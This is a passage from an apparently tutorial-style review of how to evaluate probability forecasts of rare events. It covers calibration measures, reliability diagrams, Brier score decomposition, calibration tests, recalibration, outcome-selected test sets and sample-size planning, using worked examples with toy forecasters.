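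A slope of 1 doesn't establish calibration. REBALANCED has a slope of exactly 1, yet it predicts a 16.6% risk for patients whose risk is 0.2%. *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration* (Stevens and Poppe, 2018) reviewed 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. A report of the slope should also include the intercept or the observed-to-expected ratio. For the ADNEX model of ovarian tumours, Van Calster and colleagues report a slope of 0.93 and an intercept of 0.81. The spread of the predictions was about right, but the odds of malignancy were 2.2 times what the model predicted.

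Forecasts can be miscalibrated even when the intercept and slope are both good, because the regression allows only a straight line between the two sets of log odds. For example, forecasts can be too low in the middle of the range and too high at both ends without changing the intercept or slope much.

### Drawing a reliability diagram when most forecasts are near zero

A reliability diagram can show errors of any shape. The evaluator groups the cases by forecast and plots one point per group, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the event frequency on the vertical axis. A point above the diagonal means that the forecasts in that group were too low, and a point below it means that they were too high. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) includes a diagram of 123 rain forecasts that a meteorologist published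 in 1920. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts of 40–49%, so the point for that group, at 53%, is slightly above the diagonal.

MODEL's patients fall naturally into three groups, but most real models give nearly every patient a different probability, so someone has to choose the groups. Narrow groups give noisy results, while wide ones hide local errors. *Calibrate (2022)*, which presents a tool for exploring such diagrams, warns that a small change in the number of groups can change the diagram drastically.

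Rare events make it harder to choose the groups. With ten groups of equal width (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), 9,800 of the 10,000 patients fall into the lowest group. HALVED's average forecast in that group is 0.26% and the event frequency is 0.51%, a gap too small to see on an axis that runs to 100%.

Ten groups with equal numbers of patients have the opposite fault. Nine contain only patients from MODEL's bottom group and have about two events each. The tenth mixes all the patients at 4% with all those at 25%. Suppose another forecaster gives 0.5% to the patients at 4% and 39% to those at 25%. She expects 82 events among these 1,000 patients (4 plus 78), and 82 happen, so her point for the tenth group is exactly on the diagonal even though both forecasts are badly wrong.

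According to *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index (2024)*, most of the literature favours groups whose error bars are about the same size. For a rare event, the relative error in a group's frequency depends mainly on how many events the group contains. An evaluator who cares about relative errors should therefore aim for groups with similar numbers of events rather than similar numbers of patients.

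Evaluators can avoid groups by fitting a smooth, flexible curve to the individual outcomes, usually with splines or with loess, which fits a separate small regression around each point. The curve's shape depends on how much smoothing the evaluator chooses. Van Calster and colleagues drew such a curve for ADNEX, and it was almost entirely above the diagonal.

Dimitriadis and colleagues remove that choice with isotonic regression, which assumes only that the event frequency never falls as the forecast rises. The evaluator lists the outcomes as zeros and ones, ordered from the lowest forecast to the highest. Wherever a value is higher than the next, she merges the two and gives all the merged outcomes their average, repeating until the values never fall. For example, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1. Each run of equal values acts as a group, so the data determine the number of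 groups and their boundaries.

The ends of an isotonic curve can be unreliable when events are rare. The curve assigns a frequency of exactly zero to every case ranked below the lowest-ranked event, and it ends at 100% if the case with the highest forecast is an event.

Logarithmic scales on both axes make small probabilities visible, whatever the method. On ordinary axes, HALVED's point for 9,000 patients (0.1% forecast, 0.2% observed) is in the corner and looks perfectly calibrated. On logarithmic axes, all three of HALVED's points are the same distance above the diagonal because each forecast is half the observed rate. Forecasts of zero and groups without events can't be plotted on logarithmic axes, so the evaluator has to report them separately.

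Intervals show how far chance could have moved each point. For MODEL's bottom group, with 18 events in 9,000 patients, a 95% interval for the frequency runs from about 0.12% to 0.32%. For the top group, with 50 events in 200, it runs from about 19% to 32%. HALVED's forecasts of 0.1% and 12.5% are outside these intervals.

Dimitriadis and colleagues prefer to put a band around the diagonal. They simulate many sets of outcomes on the assumption that the forecasts are right, draw the curve for each set, and shade the region that covers 90% of the curves. In their solar flare data, the American and Korean curves stay mostly inside the band. The Belgian and Dublin curves fall below it, so those forecasts were too high. (One passage of the paper calls this underprediction, which is a slip.)

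The diagram also needs a histogram of the forecasts, because a point that represents 9,000 patients looks the same as one that represents 20. *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards (2020)* reports that its severe wind forecasts were reliable up to 40–50%. Its tornado forecasts looked reliable too, but they reached only 30–40%, and there were too few high ones to check properly.

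### Calibration within subgroups

Forecasts can lie exactly on the diagonal and still misstate everyone's risk. Suppose MODEL's middle group consists of 400 women, of whom 24 have the event, and 400 men, of whom 8 do. The group's frequency is 4%, as forecast, but the risk is 6% for the women and 2% for the men. A clinic with a 3% treatment threshold would treat all the men in this group, although their risk is below the threshold.

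Strong calibration requires predicted risks to match observed frequencies for every combination of patient characteristics. Van Calster and colleagues consider this unachievable in practice and recommend separate reliability diagrams for important subgroups, whether or not the model uses the characteristic that defines them. They drew separate diagrams for women before and after menopause. The malnutrition study compared intercepts and slopes between races, sexes, hospitals and insurance types, estimating the uncertainty by resampling the patients 100 times and correcting for the number of comparisons. Without such a correction, an evaluator who checks enough subgroups will find one that looks miscalibrated by chance.

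An evaluator may also not know which subgroups to check. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a "grouping diagram" that searches for them. Within each group of similar forecasts, it splits the cases in two by their characteristics so that the event frequencies differ as much as possible. This search will always find some difference, so the evaluator should confirm it on other cases.

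### Splitting the Brier score

A little algebra separates the effect of calibration on the Brier score from that of discrimination. Take all the cases with forecast *p*, and let *f* be the share of them that are events. Like the expected score in the previous section, their average Brier score has two terms:

(*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*)

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group. If *b* is the base rate, the variance of all the outcomes is *b*(1 − *b*), and it equals the average variance within groups plus the average of (*f* − *b*)², the variance between groups. Substituting this into the average over all cases gives:

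Brier score = average of (*p* − *f*)² − average of (*f* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

The three parts of the score are calibration error, resolution and uncertainty. Resolution is higher when the forecasts separate cases with different event frequencies, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate.

MODEL has a calibration error of 0. Its resolution is 0.9 × 0.008² + 0.08 × 0.03² + 0.02 × 0.24², or 0.00128. Nine-tenths of that comes from the 200 patients in the top group.

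| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODEL | 0 | 0.00128 | 0.0099 |
| HALVED | 0.00035 | 0.00128 | 0.0099 |
| BASE RATE | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| ZERO | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| REBALANCED | 0.0813 | 0.00128 | 0.0099 |

REBALANCED's Brier score is more than ten times MODEL's, and the split shows that the whole difference is calibration error.

ZERO has a smaller calibration error than HALVED, which is a problem for anyone using this part of the score alone. Because the errors are squared, most of HALVED's calibration error comes from the top group, where its forecasts are off by 12.5 percentage points. ZERO gives every patient the same forecast, which is within one percentage point of the overall frequency.

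With real forecasts, the split depends on how the evaluator groups them, and the three parts may not add up exactly to the score. Dimitriadis and colleagues solve this with isotonic regression. They replace each forecast with its value on the isotonic curve and score the result. The calibration error is how much this improves the score, and the resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the base rate. The three parts then always add up to the score, and the method works for any proper score.

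In their solar flare results, the split shows that the Korean forecasts beat the Dublin ones on the Brier score only because they are better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.007 against 0.034. The Dublin forecasts have more resolution (0.052 against 0.035). With perfect recalibration, Dublin would score 0.159 and Korea 0.177, which reverses the ranking. Someone who can recalibrate the forecasts with past data should therefore prefer Dublin's. Both recalibrated scores are somewhat too favorable, because the recalibration uses the same outcomes as the scoring.

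Bröcker (2018), in *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression*, divides the expected value of any strictly proper score more finely by writing resolution as the information in the forecaster's data minus the information lost in turning those data into a forecast. The example of the men and women illustrates this loss. If MODEL's data included each patient's sex, giving all 800 patients 4% would discard useful information, and no reliability diagram for the whole group could show the loss.

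### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers usually summarise a reliability diagram by the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = average over all cases of |group's average forecast − group's event frequency|

Many papers, including *The Hidden Cost of Resampling (2026)*, calculate the ECE using ten groups of equal width. For rare events, the ECE is nearly always small. It is 0 for BASE RATE, 0.005 for HALVED and 0.01 for ZERO, although HALVED's probabilities are all wrong and ZERO is useless. REBALANCED is an exception, with an ECE of 0.22.

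The reason is that the ECE can't exceed the average forecast plus the base rate. Any forecaster who expects the right total number of events therefore has an ECE of at most twice the base rate, or 0.02 in the example. Shuffling MODEL's forecasts randomly among the 10,000 patients would make them useless, but their ECE would still be only about 0.014. Dividing the ECE by the base rate makes the size of the error easier to judge. HALVED's ECE is 50% of the base rate, and ZERO's is 100%. This doesn't help with BASE RATE, whose ECE is still 0.

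The ECE, too, depends on how the forecasts are grouped. The forecaster who gives 0.5% to the middle group and 39% to the top one has an ECE of 0 with ten equal-count groups and 0.0056 with ten equal-width groups. Arrieta-Ibarra and others, quoted by Dimitriadis and colleagues, write in a review that the choice of groups "enables the analyst to fudge results". Plaud and colleagues point out that opposite errors within a group cancel, so a fixed number of groups can give the wrong answer however much data there is. The remedy is to increase the number of groups roughly in proportion to the cube root of the number of cases.

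Chance, by contrast, can only raise a perfect forecaster's ECE, because the ECE averages absolute differences. In fresh samples of 10,000 patients, MODEL's ECE would average about 0.0013, a quarter of HALVED's.

Medical researchers often use a smoothed version, the integrated calibration index (ICI), which is the average distance between each forecast and the smoothed curve. *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* also defines E50 and E90, the median and 90th percentile of these distances. For rare events, the ICI is small for the same reason as the ECE. *Belgian validation of the INFLUENCE 3.0 model*, a study of breast cancer returning within five years, found that nearly all its ICI values were below 0.01. The ICI is hard to interpret without the base rate, because an ICI of 0.003 is a minor error if the average risk is 5% but a serious one if it is 0.5%.

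Squaring the distances gives the estimated calibration index, which runs from 0 to 100. *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems* notes that some models with values as low as 1.67 were poorly calibrated, and advises looking at the curve as well.

The largest errors are often more useful than the average error when most forecasts are near zero. HALVED's median error is 0.1 percentage points, but its maximum is 12.5 points, among the patients most likely to need treatment. *Predicting suicide risk in 137,112 people with severe mental illness in Finland* reports the maximum error along with the ICI and E90. It also evaluates the probabilities clinicians see in the online calculator, which shows any risk above 5% as 5%.

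Splitting the cases by outcome before measuring calibration is a mistake. Among cases where the event happened, the event frequency is 100%, so even perfectly calibrated forecasts look far too low. MODEL is perfectly calibrated, but its average forecast for patients who had the event is 14%, an apparent error of 86 points. *EVEREST (2026)* reports an ECE for its solar flare model of 0.0097 on 71,625 periods without a flare and 0.4236 on 104 periods with one. The paper attributes the higher figure to the small number of flares, but splitting by outcome raises that figure regardless of how many flares there are.

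### Tests of calibration

A significance test asks whether chance alone could explain the gap between forecasts and outcomes. The most widely used is the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which adds up a squared gap for each group:

Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic = sum of (observed events − expected events)² / (*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

Here *n* is the number of cases in the group and *p* is their average forecast. The groups usually have equal numbers of cases, though *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data (2026)* also describes a version with fixed cut-offs. If the forecasts are right and every group has enough expected events, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution. On new data, the number of degrees of freedom is the number of groups. On the data used to train the model, it is two fewer.

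For HALVED, grouped by forecast, the three terms are 81/8.99, 256/15.7 and 625/21.9, which add up to 54. With three degrees of freedom, anything above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level, and the chance of reaching 54 if the forecasts were right is about one in 100 billion. In a smaller sample of 1,000 patients and 10 events, with the same proportions, the statistic falls to 5.4 (*p* = 0.15), and the test misses the same twofold error. Because of random variation, the statistic would exceed 7.8 in about half of real samples of that size, so the test would detect the error only about half the time. The expected counts would also be too small for the chi-squared distribution to be reliable.

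Very large samples cause the opposite problem. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are only 2% too low in relative terms, such as 3.92% instead of 4%. With 10 million patients, her statistic would be 48, which is almost as strong evidence of miscalibration as HALVED's 54 with 10,000 patients.

Spiegelhalter's test needs no groups. If the forecasts are right, the Brier score for each case has an expected value of *p*(1 − *p*). Subtracting this from the actual score leaves (*y* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*), where *y* is the outcome, and the test checks whether the sum of these differences is further from zero than chance would allow:

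*Z* = sum of (*y* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*) / square root of the sum of (1 − 2*p*)² *p*(1 − *p*)

Values of *Z* beyond about ±2 are significant at the 5% level. HALVED's *Z* is 7.2 with 100 events and 2.3 with 10, so Spiegelhalter's test only just detects the error in the smaller sample. When all the forecasts are small, 1 − 2*p* is close to 1 and the test mostly compares the total number of events with the number expected. This works well for HALVED, whose errors all go in the same direction, but would work less well for forecasts whose errors cancel out.

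Van Calster and colleagues call the Hosmer–Lemeshow test outdated and object to calibration tests in general. Researchers take a non-significant result as proof of good calibration, but the sample may be too small to reveal an error. A significant result may reflect a trivial error in a huge sample. The *p*-value doesn't show the size or direction of the error in either case. The observed-to-expected ratio, reported with its interval, is simpler than either test and much more informative. For the 10-event sample, HALVED's ratio is 2, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 3.7.

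This misreading persists in *Development of a short-term prognostic model for hepatitis B-related acute-on-chronic liver failure*, which cites Hosmer–Lemeshow *p*-values of 0.68 and 0.52 as support for its model's calibration. The paper also reports a slope of 1.000 and an intercept of 0.000 in the validation patients. A logistic regression always gets these values on the data used to fit it, but on new patients they would be a remarkable coincidence, so the researchers may have first adjusted the model to the validation patients.

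Statisticians have proposed dozens of alternatives to the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) compared more than 20 tests. For each scenario, the study simulated 10,000 datasets of 200 to 5,000 cases and recorded how often each test rejected correct and incorrect models. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected correct models too often in only a few scenarios, but it missed more faults than the best alternatives. The recommended tests include GiViTI, which replaces the straight line in the recalibration regression with a flexible curve and draws a confidence belt around it. The belt shows where on the risk scale the forecasts are too high or too low.

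Spiegelhalter's test almost never rejected a model in their simulations, and they advise against relying on it alone. But they tested every model on the data used to fit it. Fitting forces the expected total to match the observed total, which removes most of what the test detects. HALVED's *Z* of 7.2 shows that the test can work well on new cases.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory's example with real data is a model of low birth weight fitted to 188 births, from which they left out two known interactions between risk factors. Most of the tests passed the model, including all five they recommend. Two older tests flagged it, and a loess curve wavered around the diagonal. They conclude that a reliability diagram should accompany any test. The advice is sound, but this example supports it only weakly. With only 58 events, a smooth curve will waver by chance, and they knew about the fault beforehand. A model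 without the interactions may also be calibrated at every forecast and wrong only within subgroups, in which case the tests that passed it gave the correct result.

Some newer tests try to avoid rejecting every model when the sample is large. One version of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test changes the reference distribution so that the result depends on the size of the error, and another applies the original test to a smaller random sample. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications (2026)* adds a tolerance, so a model fails only if it falls short by more than an amount chosen in advance. The paper deals with forecasts of continuous quantities, but the idea also applies to yes-or-no events.

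*Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family (2025)* describes a test that reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that forecasts are miscalibrated by more than a set amount until the data show otherwise. Suppose a hospital requires the observed-to-expected ratio to be between 0.8 and 1.25. With 100 events, the 95% interval for MODEL's ratio runs from about 0.82 to 1.22, so MODEL passes. With 10 events, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.9, and MODEL fails even though its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because 10 events are too few to show that the ratio is within the required range.

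Errors in the outcome data can also distort calibration tests for rare events. If 1,000 patients have forecasts of 0.01%, a single event recorded by mistake adds 8.1 to the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression (2026)* proposes a test that tolerates a few corrupted records. But a real event at a forecast of 0.01% looks just like a recording error, and it may be the best evidence that the forecast was too low. Someone should check the record before choosing a test that discounts it.

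### Recalibrating the forecasts

Miscalibration is often easy to repair. The simplest method, and the only correction REBALANCED needs, is to add the calibration intercept to every forecast's log odds. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues suggest starting with this correction when a model is used in a new hospital, and re-estimating the whole model if there is enough data, as researchers did for the coronary model in Innsbruck.

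Logistic recalibration uses both *a* and *b* from the regression. It changes HALVED's forecasts to about 0.19%, 4.2% and 24.6%, close to the true 0.2%, 4% and 25%. A related method, Platt scaling, fits a logistic curve to a model's raw scores and was designed for scores that aren't probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that applying this curve directly to calibrated probabilities makes them worse, because no setting of the curve leaves them unchanged. Their alternative, beta calibration, has a third parameter and can leave calibrated forecasts unchanged. None of these methods improves discrimination, because they keep the cases in the same order.

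Isotonic regression can correct errors of almost any shape, but it needs many events. Kavaklı and Tek (2026), in *ITU-DESC*, used it for a dementia score in the UK Biobank, where 2.27% of participants developed dementia. They split 450,369 participants into five parts and forecast each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no participant's forecast came from a model trained on that participant's outcome. They then fitted the isotonic curve to these forecasts. With more than 10,000 cases of dementia, the curve was unlikely to overfit.

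With 100 events, the curve would be much less stable. It would also give forecasts of exactly zero at the bottom of the ranking, and the log score would be infinite if any of those events happened. When there are few cases of a rare event to learn from, the two-parameter logistic correction is usually safer.

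## Choosing test cases and allowing for few events

The scores and calibration checks so far have used all 10,000 patients. Testing on a different selection of patients can reverse the ranking of the forecasters, even with a strictly proper score. Even a well-chosen set can contain too few events to rank them.

### Test sets chosen by outcome

Some reviews cover only the cases where the event happened. Others use a test set with equal numbers of events and non-events, often because someone prepared the training data that way. Both selections depend on the outcome, and both ruin the Brier score:

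| | All patients | Events only | Half events |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODEL | 0.0086 | 0.755 | 0.378 |
| HALVED | 0.0090 | 0.870 | 0.435 |
| BASE RATE | 0.0099 | 0.980 | 0.490 |
| ZERO | 0.0100 | 1 | 0.500 |
| REBALANCED | 0.0899 | 0.138 | 0.114 |
| Always 100% | 0.9900 | 0 | 0.500 |

A forecaster who gives everyone 100% gets a perfect score when tested only on the events. REBALANCED scores 0.114 and MODEL 0.378 on the half-and-half test set, the reverse of their order among all the patients. MODEL's score is even worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by giving every patient 50%.

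Both results follow from one formula. Choosing cases by outcome amounts to counting each event *w* times as heavily as each non-event. If the true probability is *q*, a forecast of *p* then has an expected Brier score proportional to:

*wq*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best forecast has *w* times the true odds. In the half-and-half test set, *w* is 99, so the best forecasts are exactly REBALANCED's. If the evaluator leaves out all the non-events, *w* is infinite and the best forecast is always 100%. The same is true for the log score. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) presents a general version of this result for any proper score and any weighting by outcome.

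REBALANCED is therefore well calibrated for the half-and-half test set, but no hospital has that mix of patients. The simplest remedy is to test on every case. If collecting data on non-events is expensive, the evaluator can take a random sample of them and count each one enough times to restore the real proportions, here 99 times. This gives the right Brier score on average, but it adds noise, because only one or two of 100 sampled non-events would come from MODEL's top group, where the forecasters differ most. The sampling alone would give the gap between MODEL and HALVED a standard error of about 0.0006, which is larger than the gap itself, 0.00035.

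### The forecaster's dilemma

The public tends to judge forecasters after a disaster. In 2012, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison each for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, though the scientists were later acquitted. Lerch and colleagues call the resulting problem the forecaster's dilemma. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy.

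They demonstrated it with a simulated quantity that follows a standard normal distribution. One forecaster knows part of what determines each value and gives the correct distribution for the rest. An "extremist" has the same knowledge but adds 2.5 to every forecast. A third lacks this knowledge and always forecasts the standard normal distribution. The researchers scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities by adding up the Brier scores for "the value will be at most *z*" over every cut-off *z*. Lower scores are better.

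| | All cases | Largest 5% of values |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecaster | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Knows nothing | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist is by far the worst over all cases but the best on the largest 5%, because very large values are mostly due to unpredictable bad luck. When the value is 2, the correct forecaster's central forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. If the quantity were much more predictable, the correct forecaster would win on the large values too. The dilemma is therefore worst for events that are hardest to forecast, such as earthquakes and recessions.

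The same reversal appeared in real economic forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, the model whose parameters and random shock sizes could change over time did best. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, a simpler model with fixed parameters beat it on both scores, both one and four quarters ahead. On the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to forecast better a year ahead than one quarter ahead, which makes little sense. The paper also cites Denrell and Fang's study of economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal*, which found that those who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

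### Emphasising extremes with a proper score

An evaluator may still care more about floods than about drizzle. Weighted scoring rules allow for this by weighting the cut-offs instead of the outcomes. The threshold-weighted version of the score above adds up Brier scores only for high cut-offs, but for every case, including those where the value turned out low. A forecaster who always predicts a flood therefore scores badly on dry days. With all the weight on cut-offs above the 95th percentile, the correct forecaster in the simulation scored 0.018, the one who knows nothing 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

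A yes-or-no event already has a set cut-off. If the event is more than 50 mm of rain, putting all the weight on 50 mm gives the ordinary Brier score for that event, averaged over every day, so the remedy is just to score all the cases.

The evaluator can still give more weight to the decision thresholds that matter to users, since both the Brier and log scores are already weighted totals over thresholds. She can also select cases using information available before the outcome, such as the season or the patient's age. For example, *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) compared rain warnings only on days when at least one of two methods gave a high probability. But forecasters who know such a rule beforehand can avoid being scored by keeping their forecasts low, so it is safer to select on something they don't control.

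Weighted scores don't make up for scarce data. Lerch and colleagues simulated tests comparing forecasts and found that weighted scores were generally no better than unweighted ones at identifying the better forecast. They explain this partly by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that when one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares the probabilities the two forecasts assigned to the observed data. The unweighted log score makes this same comparison.

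### Why the number of events matters most

A proper score favours the right forecaster on average, but a particular sample may not. Take two forecasters who each give the same probability to every case. Let *d*₁ be the difference between their scores when the event happens and *d*₀ the difference when it doesn't. With *k* events in *n* cases:

Average score difference = *d*₀ + (*k*/*n*)(*d*₁ − *d*₀)

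Only *k* is random. If the cases are independent and each has a true probability of *q*, the variance of *k*/*n* is *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*, so:

Variance of the average difference = (*d*₁ − *d*₀)² × *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*

Suppose one forecaster is exactly right and the other gives half the true probability. For a rare event, the expected difference in log score is about 0.193*q* per case, and *d*₁ and *d*₀ differ by about 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). Dividing the expected difference by its standard error gives:

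Expected difference / standard error ≈ 0.28 × √(*nq*)

Here *nq* is the expected number of events. The number of cases matters only because it affects *nq*, so 10 events in a million cases are about as informative as 10 in 10,000. A difference is significant at the 5% level when it is at least about two standard errors from zero. The right forecaster has about an 80% chance of a significant lead with 100 expected events, but about a 14% chance with 10. Against a rival whose forecasts are only 10% too low, she would need about 3,000 expected events for an 80% chance.

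When few events occur, it can be impossible to tell which of two forecasters is better, as in the earthquake example that Serafini and colleagues used to test the betting score. The example has 10,000 map cells. One forecaster gives each cell a 0.1% chance of an event and so expects 10 events, while the other gives 0.033% and expects 3.3. Their Brier scores tie when the event rate is halfway between the two forecasts, at 6.7 events per 10,000 cells. The researchers calculate an exact 95% interval for the true rate from the number of events observed, and they name a winner only if the whole interval is above or below 6.7 per 10,000.

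With 13 events, the interval runs from about 6.9 to 22 per 10,000 cells, so the first forecaster wins. With one event, it runs from almost zero to 5.6, so the second wins. Any count from 2 to 12 is inconclusive. The log score has a slightly lower tie point, about 6.1, so 12 events are enough for the first forecaster to win.

This is why most of the earlier comparisons between these two forecasts had no winner, even though one forecast is three times the other. If the second forecaster is right, the comparison is inconclusive even more often, 85% of the time with either score. With 50,000 cells and the first forecaster right, she would win on the log score about 85% of the time. Serafini and colleagues recommend doing such calculations before looking at the outcomes to check whether the expected data could distinguish the forecasts.

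### Comparing forecasters on the same cases

Forecasters usually give different cases different probabilities. To compare two forecasters, the evaluator can subtract one's score from the other's for each case and calculate the average and standard error of these differences. This is much more precise than comparing two separate averages, because an event that surprises both forecasters raises both scores, and the increases mostly cancel out.

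For MODEL and HALVED, the average difference in Brier score is 0.00035, with a standard error of 0.00016. The 95% interval, from 0.00004 to 0.00065, just excludes zero. If the two were scored on separate samples of 10,000 patients, the standard error would be 0.0012, and the evaluator would need about 56 times as many patients to match the precision of the paired comparison.

The log score separates them more clearly, with a difference about 3.0 standard errors from zero, compared with 2.2 for the Brier score. Most of the uncertainty in both differences comes from the 100 events, which are 1% of the patients but account for 86% of the variance in the Brier difference and 93% in the log difference.

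These intervals assume that the average difference is roughly normally distributed, which can fail when there are few events. Serafini and colleagues checked this assumption by simulating outcomes from their Italian earthquake forecast. With the log score, nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference 88% to 96% of the time. With the Brier score, the intervals were too narrow for some pairs of forecasts and too wide for others, and the researchers advise against using them. An alternative is to simulate many sets of outcomes assuming one forecaster is right, repeat this assuming the other is right, and see which set of simulated score differences the observed difference resembles.

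The intervals also assume that the cases are independent, but earthquakes cluster, and one storm can hit several districts. Suppose the 10,000 cases were 2,500 independent cases, each recorded in four neighbouring districts with the same forecast and outcome. There would be only 25 independent events. The true standard error would be twice the calculated one, and MODEL's lead over HALVED would no longer be significant on either score.

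Economists widely use the Diebold–Mariano test, which allows for dependence over time. It divides the average score difference by a standard error that includes the covariances between nearby differences. Forecasts made four quarters ahead, for instance, overlap with those made in the next three quarters, so the evaluator includes covariances between differences up to three quarters apart. When forecasts are grouped by storm or hospital, she can add up the differences within each group and treat each total as one observation.

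### How many events a validation study needs

A common rule of thumb in medicine is to use at least 100 events and 100 non-events, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat this as only a starting point. They advise deciding how narrow the confidence interval for each performance measure should be, calculating the sample size each requires, and using the largest.

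The calculation is simplest for the observed-to-expected ratio. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give a formula that can be rearranged as:

Events needed = (1 − base rate) / (standard error of ln(observed/expected))²

For rare events, 1 − base rate is close to 1, so the number of events needed hardly changes with the base rate, while the number of patients changes a great deal. For a model with the right total:

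| 95% interval for the ratio | Events needed | Patients at a 1% base rate | Patients at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 8 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 0.8 to 1.25 | 77 | 7,700 | 77,000 |
| 0.91 to 1.1 | 420 | 42,000 | 420,000 |
| 0.95 to 1.05 | 1,600 | 160,000 | 1.6 million |

The calibration slope often needs the most data. Riley and colleagues calculate sample sizes for a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19, 43% of whom deteriorated. Estimating the slope with a confidence interval 0.3 wide requires 949 patients and 408 events. At the interval widths they chose, the observed-to-expected ratio requires 182 events and AUROC requires 149. They also simulated calibration curves for samples of 949 patients and found that the observed risk typically varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between samples. With only 100 events, it varied by 20 to 25 points.

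*External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) found in simulations that the spread of the forecasts matters as well as the number of events. By the formula that Riley and colleagues use, MODEL needs only about 53 events for a slope interval of width 0.3. Its forecasts run from 0.2% to 25%, a 166-fold range in odds, which makes the slope easier to estimate. A model with more similar forecasts would need more events.

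For measures calculated at a threshold, Whittle and colleagues suggest an interval no wider than 0.1. For MODEL's sensitivity of 82% at a 4% threshold, this requires about 227 events, or 22,700 patients. For its positive predictive value of 8.2%, about 1,160 patients would be enough to achieve that width, but the interval would run from roughly 3% to 13%, or from about 30 false alarms per hit to 7. For rare events, the width should be proportional to the value being measured.

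These calculations give the sample needed on average. A study planned for 77 events has about a one in six chance of getting 68 or fewer. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2026) gives methods that allow for this variation and for uncertainty about how well the model will perform. An investigator can use them to choose a sample size that gives, say, a 90% chance that the interval will be narrow enough. To be 90% sure of at least 77 events, an investigator would have to plan for about 89.

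They also propose choosing a study's sample size by how much the study is expected to improve the decision about whether to use the model. For the COVID-19 model, this method required considerably fewer patients than the calibration targets did. That is plausible, because it can take fewer patients to establish that a model is worth using than to estimate its calibration slope precisely. The argument for a small study is weaker if doctors will also quote the model's probabilities to patients.

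### Testing while results accumulate

Checking results repeatedly and stopping once one forecaster is significantly ahead makes it more likely that an evaluator will declare a winner by chance. Evaluators may be tempted to do this with rare events because the evaluation can take years. Henzi and Ziegel simulated two equally good forecasters over 600 cases. Using a test at the 5% level, an evaluator who checked after 150, 300, 450 and 600 cases and stopped at the first significant result wrongly declared a winner 12% of the time. The same problem arises when someone tries a method on part of an old dataset and continues only if the result is promising.

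Their solution is the e-value, which works like a bet. To challenge the claim that HALVED is at least as good as MODEL, the evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each patient in turn. She first works out the tie point *b*, the true probability at which both forecasts have the same expected score. For the Brier score, this is the average of the two forecasts. She then chooses a probability *a* on MODEL's side of *b*, and multiplies her stake by:

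*a*/*b* if the event happens, (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*) if it does not

If HALVED is at least as good for every patient, the stake cannot grow on average, however she chooses *a*, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds even if she checks the stake after every patient and stops whenever she likes, provided she chooses each *a* before seeing that patient's outcome.

In MODEL's top group, the forecasts are 25% and 12.5%, so the tie point is 18.75%. If she uses MODEL's 25% for *a*, each event multiplies her stake by 1.33 and each non-event by 0.92. Over all 10,000 patients, the stake grows to 74, which is enough to reject the claim. With 1,000 patients and 10 events in the same proportions, the stake grows to only 1.5.

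In this example, *a* was the true probability, which a real evaluator wouldn't know. In their case study, Henzi and Ziegel set *a* three-quarters of the way from the forecast being challenged to its rival. Doing the same here would give a final stake of about 27.

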